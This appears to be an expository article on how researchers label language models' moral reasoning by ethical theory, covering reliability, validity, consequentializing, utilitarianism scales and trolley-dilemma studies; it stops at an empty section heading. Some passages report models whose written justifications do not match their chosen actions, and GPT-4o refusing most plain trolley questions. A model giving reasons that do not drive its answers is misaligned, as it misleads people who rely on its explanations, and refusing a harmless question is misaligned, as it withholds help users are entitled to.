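# Labelling language models' moral reasoning by ethical theory: reliability and validity

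## Theory labels, reliability and validity

Researchers often ask a language model a moral question and then label its answer with a theory from moral philosophy, such as utilitarian, deontological, virtue-based or care-based. Whoever assigns this theory label, a person or another model, is a rater. The labels are reliable if different raters give the same answer the same label, and valid if they capture something true about the answer or the model that wrote it. Psychologists faced questions of reliability and validity long before language models existed. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral reasoning develops in people, and the researchers who followed him used concepts from moral philosophy to define the categories in which they coded and scored people's answers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* entry.

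To call an answer "deontological", a rater picks out the reasons it gives for or against an action and decides which theory each belongs to. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. After reading about 100 answers, they listed 16 rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist (such as "Max Number of Lives") and eight as deontological (such as "Egalitarianism"), then had another language model mark which ones appeared in each answer. When they report that one model reasons more deontologically than another, they mean that a larger share of its rationales came from the deontological list.

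People want such labels partly to compare models and partly to check what training has done. Samway and colleagues found that smaller models within a family tended to give more consequentialist rationales than larger ones. They also followed four models through preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. The rationales shifted towards deontology in three of the models and away from it in the smallest, but four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

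Theory labels matter most when they are used to predict what a model will do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, point out that people already take moral advice from language models and developers are building agents that act in a person's place. The University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the allocation of transplant organs as an example in its account of a 2026 *Nature* paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind. They argue that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A hospital using a model to allocate organs would want to know whether it would sacrifice one patient's claim whenever doing so helped more patients, and a theory label looks like a short answer.

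### Four families of theory

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something connected with it, such as a general rule requiring acts of that kind. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. In the classic version, an act is right only if it produces a greater total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally, than anything else the agent could have done. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Consequentialism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of promises. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, and the fact that the agent promised is morally irrelevant in itself.

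Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty to keep promises or a ban on killing the innocent. On the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their results. *Deontological Ethics* (Alexander and Moore, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the standard case of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Consequentialism seems to require the killing if nothing else is at stake, while a deontologist can forbid it outright.

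Virtue ethicists begin with character. They ask what someone would do if they had virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion, and the practical wisdom to apply them well. They treat the virtues as basic. A consequentialist would instead explain a virtue as a trait that yields good results, and a deontologist would explain it as the trait of someone who reliably does their duty.

Care ethicists focus on relationships, on who depends on whom, and on what a particular person needs. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings developed the approach in the 1980s in opposition to theories that put impartial rules first. Its boundaries are less settled than those of the other families of theories. Writers most often define care as a practice or a virtue, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* entry, and some philosophers classify the whole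 approach as a form of virtue ethics. Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay object to this classification, partly because it overlooks care as work.

Utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all talk about consequences, rules and character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. The utilitarian points out that helping will increase well-being, the deontologist cites a rule such as treating others as one would wish to be treated, and the virtue ethicist observes that helping would be charitable. The theories disagree about which of these facts is the basic explanation. The prompts in *OMIT the Action* (2026) follow the same idea. They instruct a model to reason strictly as a Kantian (a deontologist in the tradition of Immanuel Kant), a virtue ethicist or a care ethicist, and they forbid appeals to the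 rival theories' concerns "as primary reasons". A Kantian may mention a harm but not treat it as the deciding reason. A rater therefore has to identify the primary reason in a text, and in many texts it is not stated.

### One answer, two labels

Take an invented case. A doctor's patient has a dangerous infection and refuses to tell his partner. The doctor asks a language model what to do, and the model answers in five points:

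1. You promised the patient confidentiality.
2. Breaking that promise would weaken trust in doctors.
3. His partner faces serious harm.
4. A caring doctor would first urge him to tell her himself.
5. If he refuses, warn her.

A sensible rater could label the whole answer deontological. It opens with a promise, which binds the doctor before anyone has weighed the consequences. The partner also has a claim to be warned, and the advice to approach the patient first seems meant to respect both obligations as far as possible.

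A second, equally careful rater labels it utilitarian. This rater takes point 2 to explain point 1: the promise matters because patients who stop trusting doctors stop telling them things. The rater treats point 3 as a harm and thinks the model recommends breaking the confidence because that harm is larger than the damage to trust.

Both raters read the words correctly, but they disagree about whether point 2 gives the basis for the promise or adds a separate worry, and the answer doesn't settle which. Point 4 only adds more possible labels. "A caring doctor" describes a character, which suggests virtue ethics, but the advice also relies on the relationship between patient and partner, which suggests care ethics.

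Published categories have the same problem. Samway and colleagues classify "Save the Vulnerable" as deontological, while the care prompt in *OMIT the Action* prioritizes the needs of vulnerable people. A sentence about protecting a child could therefore get a different label in each study even if no rater made a mistake. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rationales could belong to deontology, consequentialism or a theory they left out, depending on context.

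### Verdict, reasoning trace and post-hoc explanation

Raters also need to know which part of an answer they are labelling. The verdict is the action or judgment that the answer ends with, here point 5. Points 1 to 4 come before it and form a reasoning trace. If the doctor had demanded a yes or no first and asked for reasons afterwards, the same four points would have been a post-hoc explanation. This distinction matters even if the wording is identical, because only text written before the verdict can have helped to produce it.

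Models give different rationales depending on whether they reason before or after deciding. Samway and colleagues ran their dilemmas both ways and scored the rationales on a scale from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). The average was 0.05 when the models reasoned first and 0.23 when they decided first and explained later. Models that reasoned first also chose to save the larger group more often. A researcher who labelled only the explanations would have described these models as more consequentialist than one who labelled only the reasoning traces.

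Some study designs fix the order without much comment. The main prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) requires the model to give a verdict on someone's behaviour, then write one sentence naming either deontology or utilitarianism as the framework it relied on. That sentence is a post-hoc explanation in which the model labels itself, and the format leaves no room for anything like point 4.

Reasoning traces have their own weakness, because models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write out. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Researchers tested verdicts in all but one of the papers and asked for justifications in 33, but they never investigated whether the models had based their verdicts on those justifications. Verdicts are also an imperfect measure of a model's judgment. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral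 Judgment* (2026) reports that the answer word, its printed position and the option's label all influence a model's yes-or-no answers.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated. Two raters with the same instructions should give the same text the same label, but the doctor's answer showed how they can disagree. Agreement statistics measure the extent of this disagreement.

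Labels should also be stable over time. The same rater should give an answer the same label a month later, and the model, given the same question again, should write an answer that gets the same label. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, points out that a model repeats itself almost perfectly if researchers set it always to choose the most probable next word, but that this setting may be the least representative of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Companies also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so stability has to be tested again for each version.

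A model should give equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to value saving more lives and to prefer humans to animals. When other researchers changed the option names from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of those preferences reversed. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) poses a harder test of whether a model can keep applying one ethical stance coherently when the prompt varies and the underlying moral tension stays the same.

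Deciding whether two versions of a case are equivalent takes some moral judgment. If a retelling of the doctor's case makes the infection mild, a new label may be correct. In the driving dilemmas, every model gave more deontological rationales when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when they differed. This is hardly unreliability, because counting lives gives no reason to prefer one group over another of the same size. But it does make it risky to conclude that a model is a deontologist because it gave a deontological answer. Virtue ethicists give a similar warning about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing their reasons.

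### Validity

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is claimed to capture. Lin follows the modern view in psychology that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the instrument itself. A label can therefore be valid as a description of a paragraph but not of the model that wrote it. Researchers support an interpretation with several kinds of evidence. For theory labels, the most important kinds are content, agreement with other measures, and prediction.

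Content evidence concerns whether the dilemmas and categories cover everything the label is meant to describe. Lin's example of poor coverage is a study of moral reasoning that uses only trolley problems, which ask whom a runaway vehicle should hit. The set of categories can also be too narrow. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five frameworks: the usual three, one about what a person can justify to everyone affected, and one about mutual advantage. It has no framework for care, so a rater using its scheme would probably label point 4 as virtue ethics.

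Labels also depend on how the theories are defined. *Incoherent by Design?* associates virtue ethics more with emotional than with cold reasoning, but many virtue ethicists reject the view that inclination rather than rational choice moves the virtuous person. A rater who learned the paper's definition might label a response as virtue ethics because its tone is warm.

Agreement with other measures means that independent ways of measuring the same property should give the same result. If raters call a model deontological based on its prose, its choices should also look deontological in cases where the theories favour different options.

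Prediction is a stricter test of a label because it involves cases that the raters have not seen. Suppose nobody could ever discover the doctor's broken confidence, so that trust in doctors is no longer at risk. If the utilitarian rater was right, the model should no longer count the promise as a reason, whereas it still should if the deontological rater was right.

Samway and colleagues found that, across models, the rationales in the traces tracked the models' choices much better than the rationales in post-hoc explanations did. The theory headings used to group the rationales tracked them less well. For example, "Egalitarianism" is listed as deontological, yet models that used it often were also more likely to save the larger group, as were models that often cited the number of lives. In this case the rationale was informative about the models' choices, but its theory heading would have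 misled anyone who expected deontologists to ignore numbers.

This evidence can accumulate only if the labels are reliable. Lin compares an unreliable measure to a thermometer whose readings for one healthy person jump from normal to a high fever and then to well below normal. Nobody could detect a real fever with it. If one rater labels the doctor's answer deontological and another labels it utilitarian, any prediction drawn from the label depends on who rated the answer.

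But a perfectly repeatable measurement may still be worthless. Lin's other example is a clinical thermometer, which gives the same maximum reading every time it is put in boiling water. Raters could likewise agree to call every answer that contains the word "promise" deontological. They would then agree on all such answers, including the doctor's, without considering why the promise matters.

Something similar may explain the results in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which assessed 13 models using Kohlberg's ordered stages of moral reasoning. The models overwhelmingly produced language from stages 5 and 6, the top of the scale, regardless of their size or the prompting strategy, and were highly consistent across dilemmas. In some models, the stated justifications did not match the chosen actions. The paper suggests that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people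 want, taught them how mature moral reasoning sounds, though it presents this as an inference from correlation. A more mundane possibility is that the scoring mostly picks up vocabulary. Under either explanation, the nearly identical scores are poor evidence that the models reason alike.

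## Deciding what a label claims, and what a verdict can show

A rater who labels an answer "utilitarian" could be making any of three claims, each harder to support than the one before. A mention claim is that the answer contains a consideration (a single reason for or against an action) that is relevant under the theory. An argument claim is that the answer gets from its reasons to its verdict in the way the theory prescribes. A disposition claim is that the model tends to follow the theory, including in untested cases.

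Mention claims are so easy to satisfy for the doctor's answer that all four labels are true when read this way, so the two raters who disagreed were not contradicting each other.

Argument claims are harder to support because the answer skips a step. A classical utilitarian would have to compare the harm to the partner with the damage to trust, then recommend the warning because it leaves people better off in total. The answer lists both harms but doesn't compare them. A deontologist would have to explain why a duty to the partner overrides the duty of confidentiality, which the answer also doesn't do. Each rater supplied the missing step from a theory. A more careful rater might record that the answer is compatible with both arguments but makes neither.

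A single answer can't support a claim about a model's disposition. A researcher would also have to see what the model advises when the infection is mild, when the partner already suspects, or when the doctor made no promise. Even then, the result would probably be a matter of degree. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, argue that few if any people outside philosophy are full utilitarians, and that ordinary people approximate a theory more or less closely, in some respects and not in others. They also advise against simply asking people which theory they hold, because people often can't tell which factors drive their judgments, and those who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract tend not to reject the opposing deontological ones. Researchers should be at least as suspicious of a model's claim to be utilitarian.

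### One set of verdicts, several theories

Verdicts have one advantage over prose as evidence for a disposition claim, because a model can't earn a label just by using the right vocabulary. But very different theories can give the same verdicts. Philosophers have worked this out in most detail for consequentialism, using a technique called consequentializing. They take a theory that isn't consequentialist and build a consequentialist theory that agrees with it about every act.

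Suppose a deontologist holds that the doctor must first ask the patient to tell his partner, and may warn her only if he refuses. Following the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, a philosopher could build the matching theory in four steps:

1. List the deontologist's verdicts on which acts are permissible and which are wrong, for every possible situation.
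2. Describe the outcome of each act broadly, as everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. The outcome of warning the partner at once then includes the fact that the doctor broke a confidence without asking.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the wrong acts available in the same situation.
4. Add the act-consequentialist rule that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

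Under the new theory, the doctor should also ask first, and only the reason differs. The deontologist thinks warning the partner at once is wrong because it violates a duty, while under the new theory it is wrong because its outcome ranks too low.

Some duties need a further adjustment. According to common sense, Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But two broken promises are worse than one, so if everyone shared the same ranking, Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually give each person a separate ranking, so that Abe's gives more weight to his own broken promise than to other people's. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives an extreme version, in which an absolute ban on lying becomes an instruction for each agent to assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

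A Kantian theory can also be built to give utilitarian verdicts. A Kantian might hold that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity, then add that an act shows this respect only when it maximizes pleasure minus pain. Few Kantians would accept the addition, but no one could tell from the verdicts alone that the theory was Kantian rather than utilitarian.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories can't be represented as consequentialist. He takes the core of consequentialism to be that everyone should maximize one thing, the good, which he represents as a single ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory's verdicts fit such a ranking only if they meet three conditions. The verdicts on a set of options must not depend on who is choosing. Every situation must contain at least one permissible act. And if one option is right and another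 wrong when both are available, the wrong one can't be right in any other situation where the right one is available.

Abe's promise already fails the condition about who is choosing. A theory with several absolute rights can fail the condition about permissible acts, because an agent may be unable to avoid violating one of them. To show how a theory can fail the last condition, Brown invents a "satisficing" utilitarianism that permits any act producing at least 80% of the well-being of the best alternative. If the available outcomes are worth 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so an agent may choose 100 or 120 but not 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cut-off drops to 80, so the agent may choose 80 even though 100 is still available. The theory fails the condition because no single ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first situation and level with it in the second.

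Consequentializers can answer some of these objections. They can accept a different ranking for each person, though Brown replies that there is then no one thing that everybody ought to maximize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses to situations with no permissible act. James Dreier sees no need to find a consequentialist match for a theory that implies such situations, because he considers any such theory implausible. Martin Peterson allows a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some alternative, but Brown's definition rules out circular rankings.

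Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, agree with Brown that limits exist, and borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium slice when there is also a big one and a small one, but not once the big one has gone. No fixed ranking of the slices yields both verdicts. A consequentializer could redescribe the medium slice in the second case as "the biggest slice on offer". But if an option's description includes its whole context, each option occurs only once, and a ranking can match any set of verdicts, so a successful match is uninformative.

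Dietrich and List therefore describe a theory by its verdicts and also by which properties it treats as mattering and how they matter. Their view is close to an old complaint against consequentializing. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong, so a theory that starts from the badness has the explanation backwards. Some philosophers doubt that the labels "deontological" and "consequentialist" even exclude each other. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, argues that they don't when properly defined.

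A rater can't infer from a list of verdicts that a model is "consequentialist" or "deontological" in general, least of all from the few dozen verdicts that a typical experiment collects. But most raters have a narrower theory in mind, such as classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by overall well-being. If a model's verdict is that the transplant surgeon should spare the healthy patient even when killing him would produce more well-being overall, that verdict conflicts with classical utilitarianism, though other forms of consequentialism might allow it. Verdicts can therefore count against a precisely stated theory, but many rival theories are usually consistent with the same verdicts.

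### Rules of thumb, plural duties and care

Reading the reasons as well as the verdict helps only a limited amount. Brown separates a criterion of rightness, which states which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. Someone who wants to maximize the good may do better by following rules of thumb, just as a person trying to fall asleep does better by not aiming directly at sleep.

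A utilitarian doctor could have a firm rule against weighing whether to keep each confidence, because doctors who do so often judge wrongly. In the moment this doctor would think only about the promise, and would keep it even if nobody could ever discover the breach. The test of removing the risk to trust would therefore fail to identify the doctor as a utilitarian, although it seemed to separate the utilitarian and deontological readings of the running example. A better question is whether the doctor would give up the rule on learning that it does more harm than good. Similarly, a language model's reasoning trace shows at most the procedure it used, so a rater who infers the criterion behind that procedure is guessing.

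Ross's own theory causes a different problem. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, not harming others and doing good. He called them prima facie duties because each counts but can be outweighed by another, and he thought no formula settles which should take priority. On this view, the doctor's promise and the harm to the partner both matter in themselves, and the verdict comes from judging that the harm is weightier in this case.

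Ross may fit the model's answer better than anyone discussed so far, and philosophers class him as a deontologist. Yet a rater who treats every appeal to harm as utilitarian would count point 3 against that label, and so would a scheme that sorts rationales into two theory lists, as Samway and colleagues' does. Ross recognizes a duty to help people and can care how many it helps, but he denies that helping is the whole of morality. A text shows this denial only if it says whether the promise may be broken when breaking and keeping it would do equal good. Ross thought breaking it would still be wrong.

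The dispute over whether care ethics is a form of virtue ethics complicates point 4. Michael Slote treats caring as a virtue, a motive that makes a person's acts good. On that view, both labels can apply to the same reasoning, so a rater should not have to choose between them. Virginia Held replies that virtue ethics is about the character of individuals, while care ethics is about relations between people. Nel Noddings adds that care is complete only when the person cared for receives it as care.

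The dispute suggests that an answer fits virtue ethics better if it discusses only what a good doctor would be like, and care ethics better if it discusses how the patient will take the advice and what will happen to the couple afterwards. Point 4 is a single sentence that discusses neither, so a codebook (the written definitions and rules that raters follow) would have to allow both labels or merge them.

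### What sacrificial dilemmas measure

Psychologists have nonetheless labelled many people by verdict alone, usually with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill one person to save several. By convention, endorsing the killing counts as a "utilitarian" judgment and rejecting it counts as a "deontological" one.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) objected in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* that endorsing a sacrificial killing shows only that a person rejects, or overrides, one rule against harm. That person might still hold strict rules about lying or property, or care about nobody else. Utilitarianism also aims to promote everyone's good impartially. If sacrificial verdicts express that aim, people who endorse such killings should be more impartial in other situations too.

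They tested this in four online studies of Americans. The figures in parentheses are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In Study 1, 194 participants judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge case, where pushing a stranger off a bridge stops a trolley that would kill five people. Those who endorsed more of the killings scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (0.29) and were more tolerant of business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). In Study 2, 283 people said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to charity. Those who endorsed more killings offered slightly less (−0.12), but this relationship was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

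Studies 3 and 4 measured views closer to what utilitarians believe. In Study 3, with 190 people, judging the killings less wrong had almost no relationship (−0.03) with views such as that rich people ought to help the poor abroad. In Study 4, 232 people judged new dilemmas in which the impartial choice would plainly do more good, for example by saving a larger number of lives abroad instead of one at home. Their answers were also almost unrelated to their verdicts on the sacrificial dilemmas (−0.04).

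The link between sacrificial verdicts and psychopathy is the finding people remember, but it is modest and disappeared in Study 3. The lack of a link with impartial concern is more consistent and matters more for labelling. In Study 4, participants could give away part of a real bonus of up to $1. Neither their sacrificial verdicts nor their impartial ones, the researchers' alternative measure, predicted how much they gave. This may be because the sums were tiny and 41% gave nothing.

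In response, Kahane and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They wrote 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers review them, including committed utilitarians such as Peter Singer and opponents of consequentialism. They then gave 960 people a revised list of 77 statements and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They kept nine statements, in two groups. Five measure support for impartial beneficence, such as the view that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

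The two groups of statements fitted the answers well, scoring 0.97 on an index where the researchers required at least 0.95. When they fitted a longer list of 15 statements to a single dimension, the index fell to 0.29. Among ordinary people, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm were independent, and those with more empathic concern tended to score higher on the first and lower on the second. Among moral philosophers the two were closely associated, as one would expect of people who have learned utilitarianism as a single theory.

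"Utilitarian" is therefore two labels when applied to the general public, and sacrificial dilemmas measure only the one about harm. The researchers also dropped a group of statements about truth-telling and promise-keeping from the scale, partly because few people of any persuasion think that lying or breaking a promise is never permissible. That is reasonable for a measure of utilitarianism, but we could infer little from a model's score about how the model treats the doctor's promise.

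### Two inclinations in one choice

A choice to kill one person and save five could come from strong concern for the five or from weak reluctance to kill. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, estimates the two separately by using two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, the harmful act has the better overall result, so concern for results favours the act and reluctance to harm opposes it. In a congruent dilemma, the harm outweighs the benefit, as when killing someone would only save a parked car, so both inclinations oppose the act.

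Let *U* be the probability that concern for results decides the response, and *D* the probability that reluctance to harm decides it when concern for results does not. People then reject the harmful act at these rates:

- congruent dilemmas: *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- incongruent dilemmas: (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives *U*. Dividing the incongruent rate by (1 − *U*) then gives *D*. Take two invented people, Ana and Ben, who each reject half of the killings that would save more lives:

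| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 50% | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91 |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56 |

An ordinary sacrificial test would give Ana and Ben the same score. Process dissociation shows that Ana cares more about results and is more reluctant to cause harm than Ben, who is fairly indifferent to both.

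This bears on the psychopathy findings. People with antisocial traits may endorse more killings because their *D* is low, without being unusually concerned to save lives, and Kahane and colleagues think this likely. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* uses process dissociation and philosophers' judgments to reply to their 2015 studies. Under the paper's definition, a judgment is characteristically utilitarian when deliberate cost-benefit reasoning motivates it. This requires less than impartial concern for everyone, so the two sides disagree partly about what the label means. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, extends process dissociation to dilemmas where the person sacrificed is oneself, which at least keeps selfish judgments from being counted as utilitarian.

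In these dilemmas, the harmful option is nearly always to act and the harmless option is to do nothing, so a person who just prefers not to get involved will look deontological. Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model in 2017 to separate this preference from moral judgment. They added dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, and varied whether acting has better or worse results overall. They use the pattern of responses across the four versions to estimate sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). Estimating *I* would be useful for language models, because a habit of answering "no" or declining to get involved could easily be mistaken for following a moral principle.

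The main philosophical objection is that neither inclination is a theory. Kahane and colleagues point out that reluctance to harm and concern to save lives look like two of Ross's duties, so the conflict between them is within a deontological framework. Ana, who is high on both, resembles Ross far more than a utilitarian. A strict utilitarian would have no separate reluctance to harm, since for them only the number of lives counts. They would reject every pointless killing and accept every beneficial one, so *U* would equal 1 and the formula for *D* would divide zero by zero.

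The equations also assume that both inclinations are equally strong in the two kinds of dilemma, though a pointless killing may well provoke a stronger reaction than a useful one. They rely, too, on the experimenter's view of which acts have better results. A participant who doubts that a falling body could stop a trolley will refuse to push someone in front of it for utilitarian reasons, and this refusal will raise their *D* score. The CNI model has the same problem, and it also relies on the experimenter's view of which norms apply. Both methods need answers to many dilemmas, so neither can label a single text.

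### Verdicts from language models

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 language models from 2023 and 2024. The models' ratings shifted with the wording of the instructions, so the researchers wrote six versions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. Each model reasoned about each of the nine statements before rating its agreement from 1 to 7. It did this ten times per version, giving 540 answers in all. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 model scores because the answers varied too much, using a cut-off they chose by looking at a graph.

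They compared the models with Kahane and colleagues' sample of the public, which averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. Of the 14 models with a usable beneficence score, 10 scored significantly above the public, and of the 11 with a usable harm score, 9 scored significantly below it. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an extreme case, scored 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm. The researchers conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public nor any school of moral philosophers in the comparison.

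"Strongly endorse" overstates several models' support for beneficence. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral averaged 4.43 and 4.21 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored about 3.1, below the public. In general, smaller models endorsed beneficence more, and larger ones came closer to ordinary people. The finding that models reject harm is more robust. Results were similar for nine models on 90 extra statements that GPT-4 drafted and three experts checked, although GPT-4 wrote them to resemble the originals.

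One label is not enough for a model like Gemini 1.0 Pro. A researcher who gave it only sacrificial dilemmas might well call it deontological, while one who asked only about charity would call it utilitarian. But agreeing with a statement about charity isn't the same as giving impartial advice. Kahane and colleagues also established the scale's two-part structure in people, so a model's answers may not divide in the same way.

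Direct verdicts have also produced false labels. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was far more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. o1-mini was no longer available.

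The original trolley prompt contained a statement that the model knew the trolley problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no and give the number of deaths. Himmelreich sent it 1,000 times to each model, did the same for the footbridge case, and found the same broad pattern as the original study. Then he varied the prompt, with 100 requests per version. In one version he reversed the order of "Yes or No", in another he described the scenario in full instead of naming it, and in a third he asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, omitting the reversed-order version.

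| | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the remaining 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer. Because it usually gave no verdict, its low "yes" rate alone isn't enough to label it deontological. With the permissibility wording, it said yes 99% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini reasons before answering, yet GPT-4o-mini said yes every time to the original prompt, so the trolley results don't support the idea that reasoning makes models utilitarian.

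Himmelreich thinks the model refused because "Should I...?" asks for advice, which set off its safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because the version with a full description got 100% "yes" answers, and it changed the opening of the prompt but, by his account, not the question. Perhaps the combination of a request for advice and the bare name of a famous dilemma made the model evasive. Either way, his central point holds that researchers should report refusals separately and never count them as moral positions.

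The footbridge result partly held. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed pushing 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o never did. But o3's rate fell to 9% under the permissibility wording, and with the original prompt both reasoning models mostly refused. The highest rate, 92%, came from GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering. Its answers are hard to interpret because in the trolley case it answered "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

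Answers also varied by date. The same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, but he had not recorded the field that might have revealed this. His study also covers only one company's models, all now superseded, and only forced yes-or-no answers.

He concludes that all four models have a "utilitarian default" in the trolley case. The evidence for this label is much weaker than the evidence that GPT-4o wasn't being deontological when it refused. A classical utilitarian would say that sacrificing one life to save five is required, which is a stronger claim than saying it is permissible. Many deontologists also permit pulling the lever, because the one death is a side effect, but forbid the push, because it uses a person as a means. GPT-4o approved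 of pulling the lever almost every time under the clearer wordings and never approved of the push. On verdicts alone, that pattern fits those deontologists better than it fits a utilitarian.

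## Scoring open answers with a manual: the Kohlberg interview

Kohlberg scored people's reasons separately from their verdicts. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, the only druggist who can supply the drug charges more than Heinz can pay, and Heinz has to decide whether to steal it. In principle, either answer can be scored at any stage of moral reasoning. The interviewer asks why, then asks more open questions about what Heinz should do, rather than what he would do. Kohlberg began with 84 boys, and he and his colleagues spent about twenty years developing a system for scoring answers like theirs. *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Colby and Kohlberg, 1987) contains the finished manual. The difficulties they had in scoring answers reliably are worth knowing about before labelling a language model's answers.

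### Six stages, and the theories inside them

Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, define the six stages roughly as follows:

| Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying rules and authorities, and avoiding punishment |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests, often through a fair exchange |
| 3 | Living up to what people expect of a good son, sister or friend |
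| 4 | Doing one's duty as a citizen and keeping society running |
| 5 | Respecting basic rights and a social contract that people enter freely |
| 6 | Following universal principles that treat every person as an end |

Kohlberg called Stages 1 and 2 preconventional, 3 and 4 conventional, and 5 and 6 postconventional. He thought people move up one stage at a time, and that each stage is a better way of handling moral problems than the one below it.

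A single stage can include reasons from different moral theories. At Stage 5, people uphold the social contract because it protects everyone's rights, ensures impartiality, and promotes the greatest good for the greatest number. A philosopher would call the last of these reasons utilitarian, but not the first. Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, also note the "utilitarian overtones" of Stage 5. A utilitarian and a defender of absolute rights could therefore get the same score. Stage 6 is much closer to Kant and, as defined, has no obvious place for a utilitarian, so Kohlberg's ranking has a built-in philosophical preference.

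Appealing to a rule also doesn't place someone at a particular stage. Elm and Weber give the example of a person who worries about breaking the law. The reasoning is at Stage 2 if the person is worried about going to jail, and at Stage 4 if the person is worried about maintaining social order. A rater who labelled any answer containing the word "law" as "deontological" would miss this difference.

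### From a sentence to a stage

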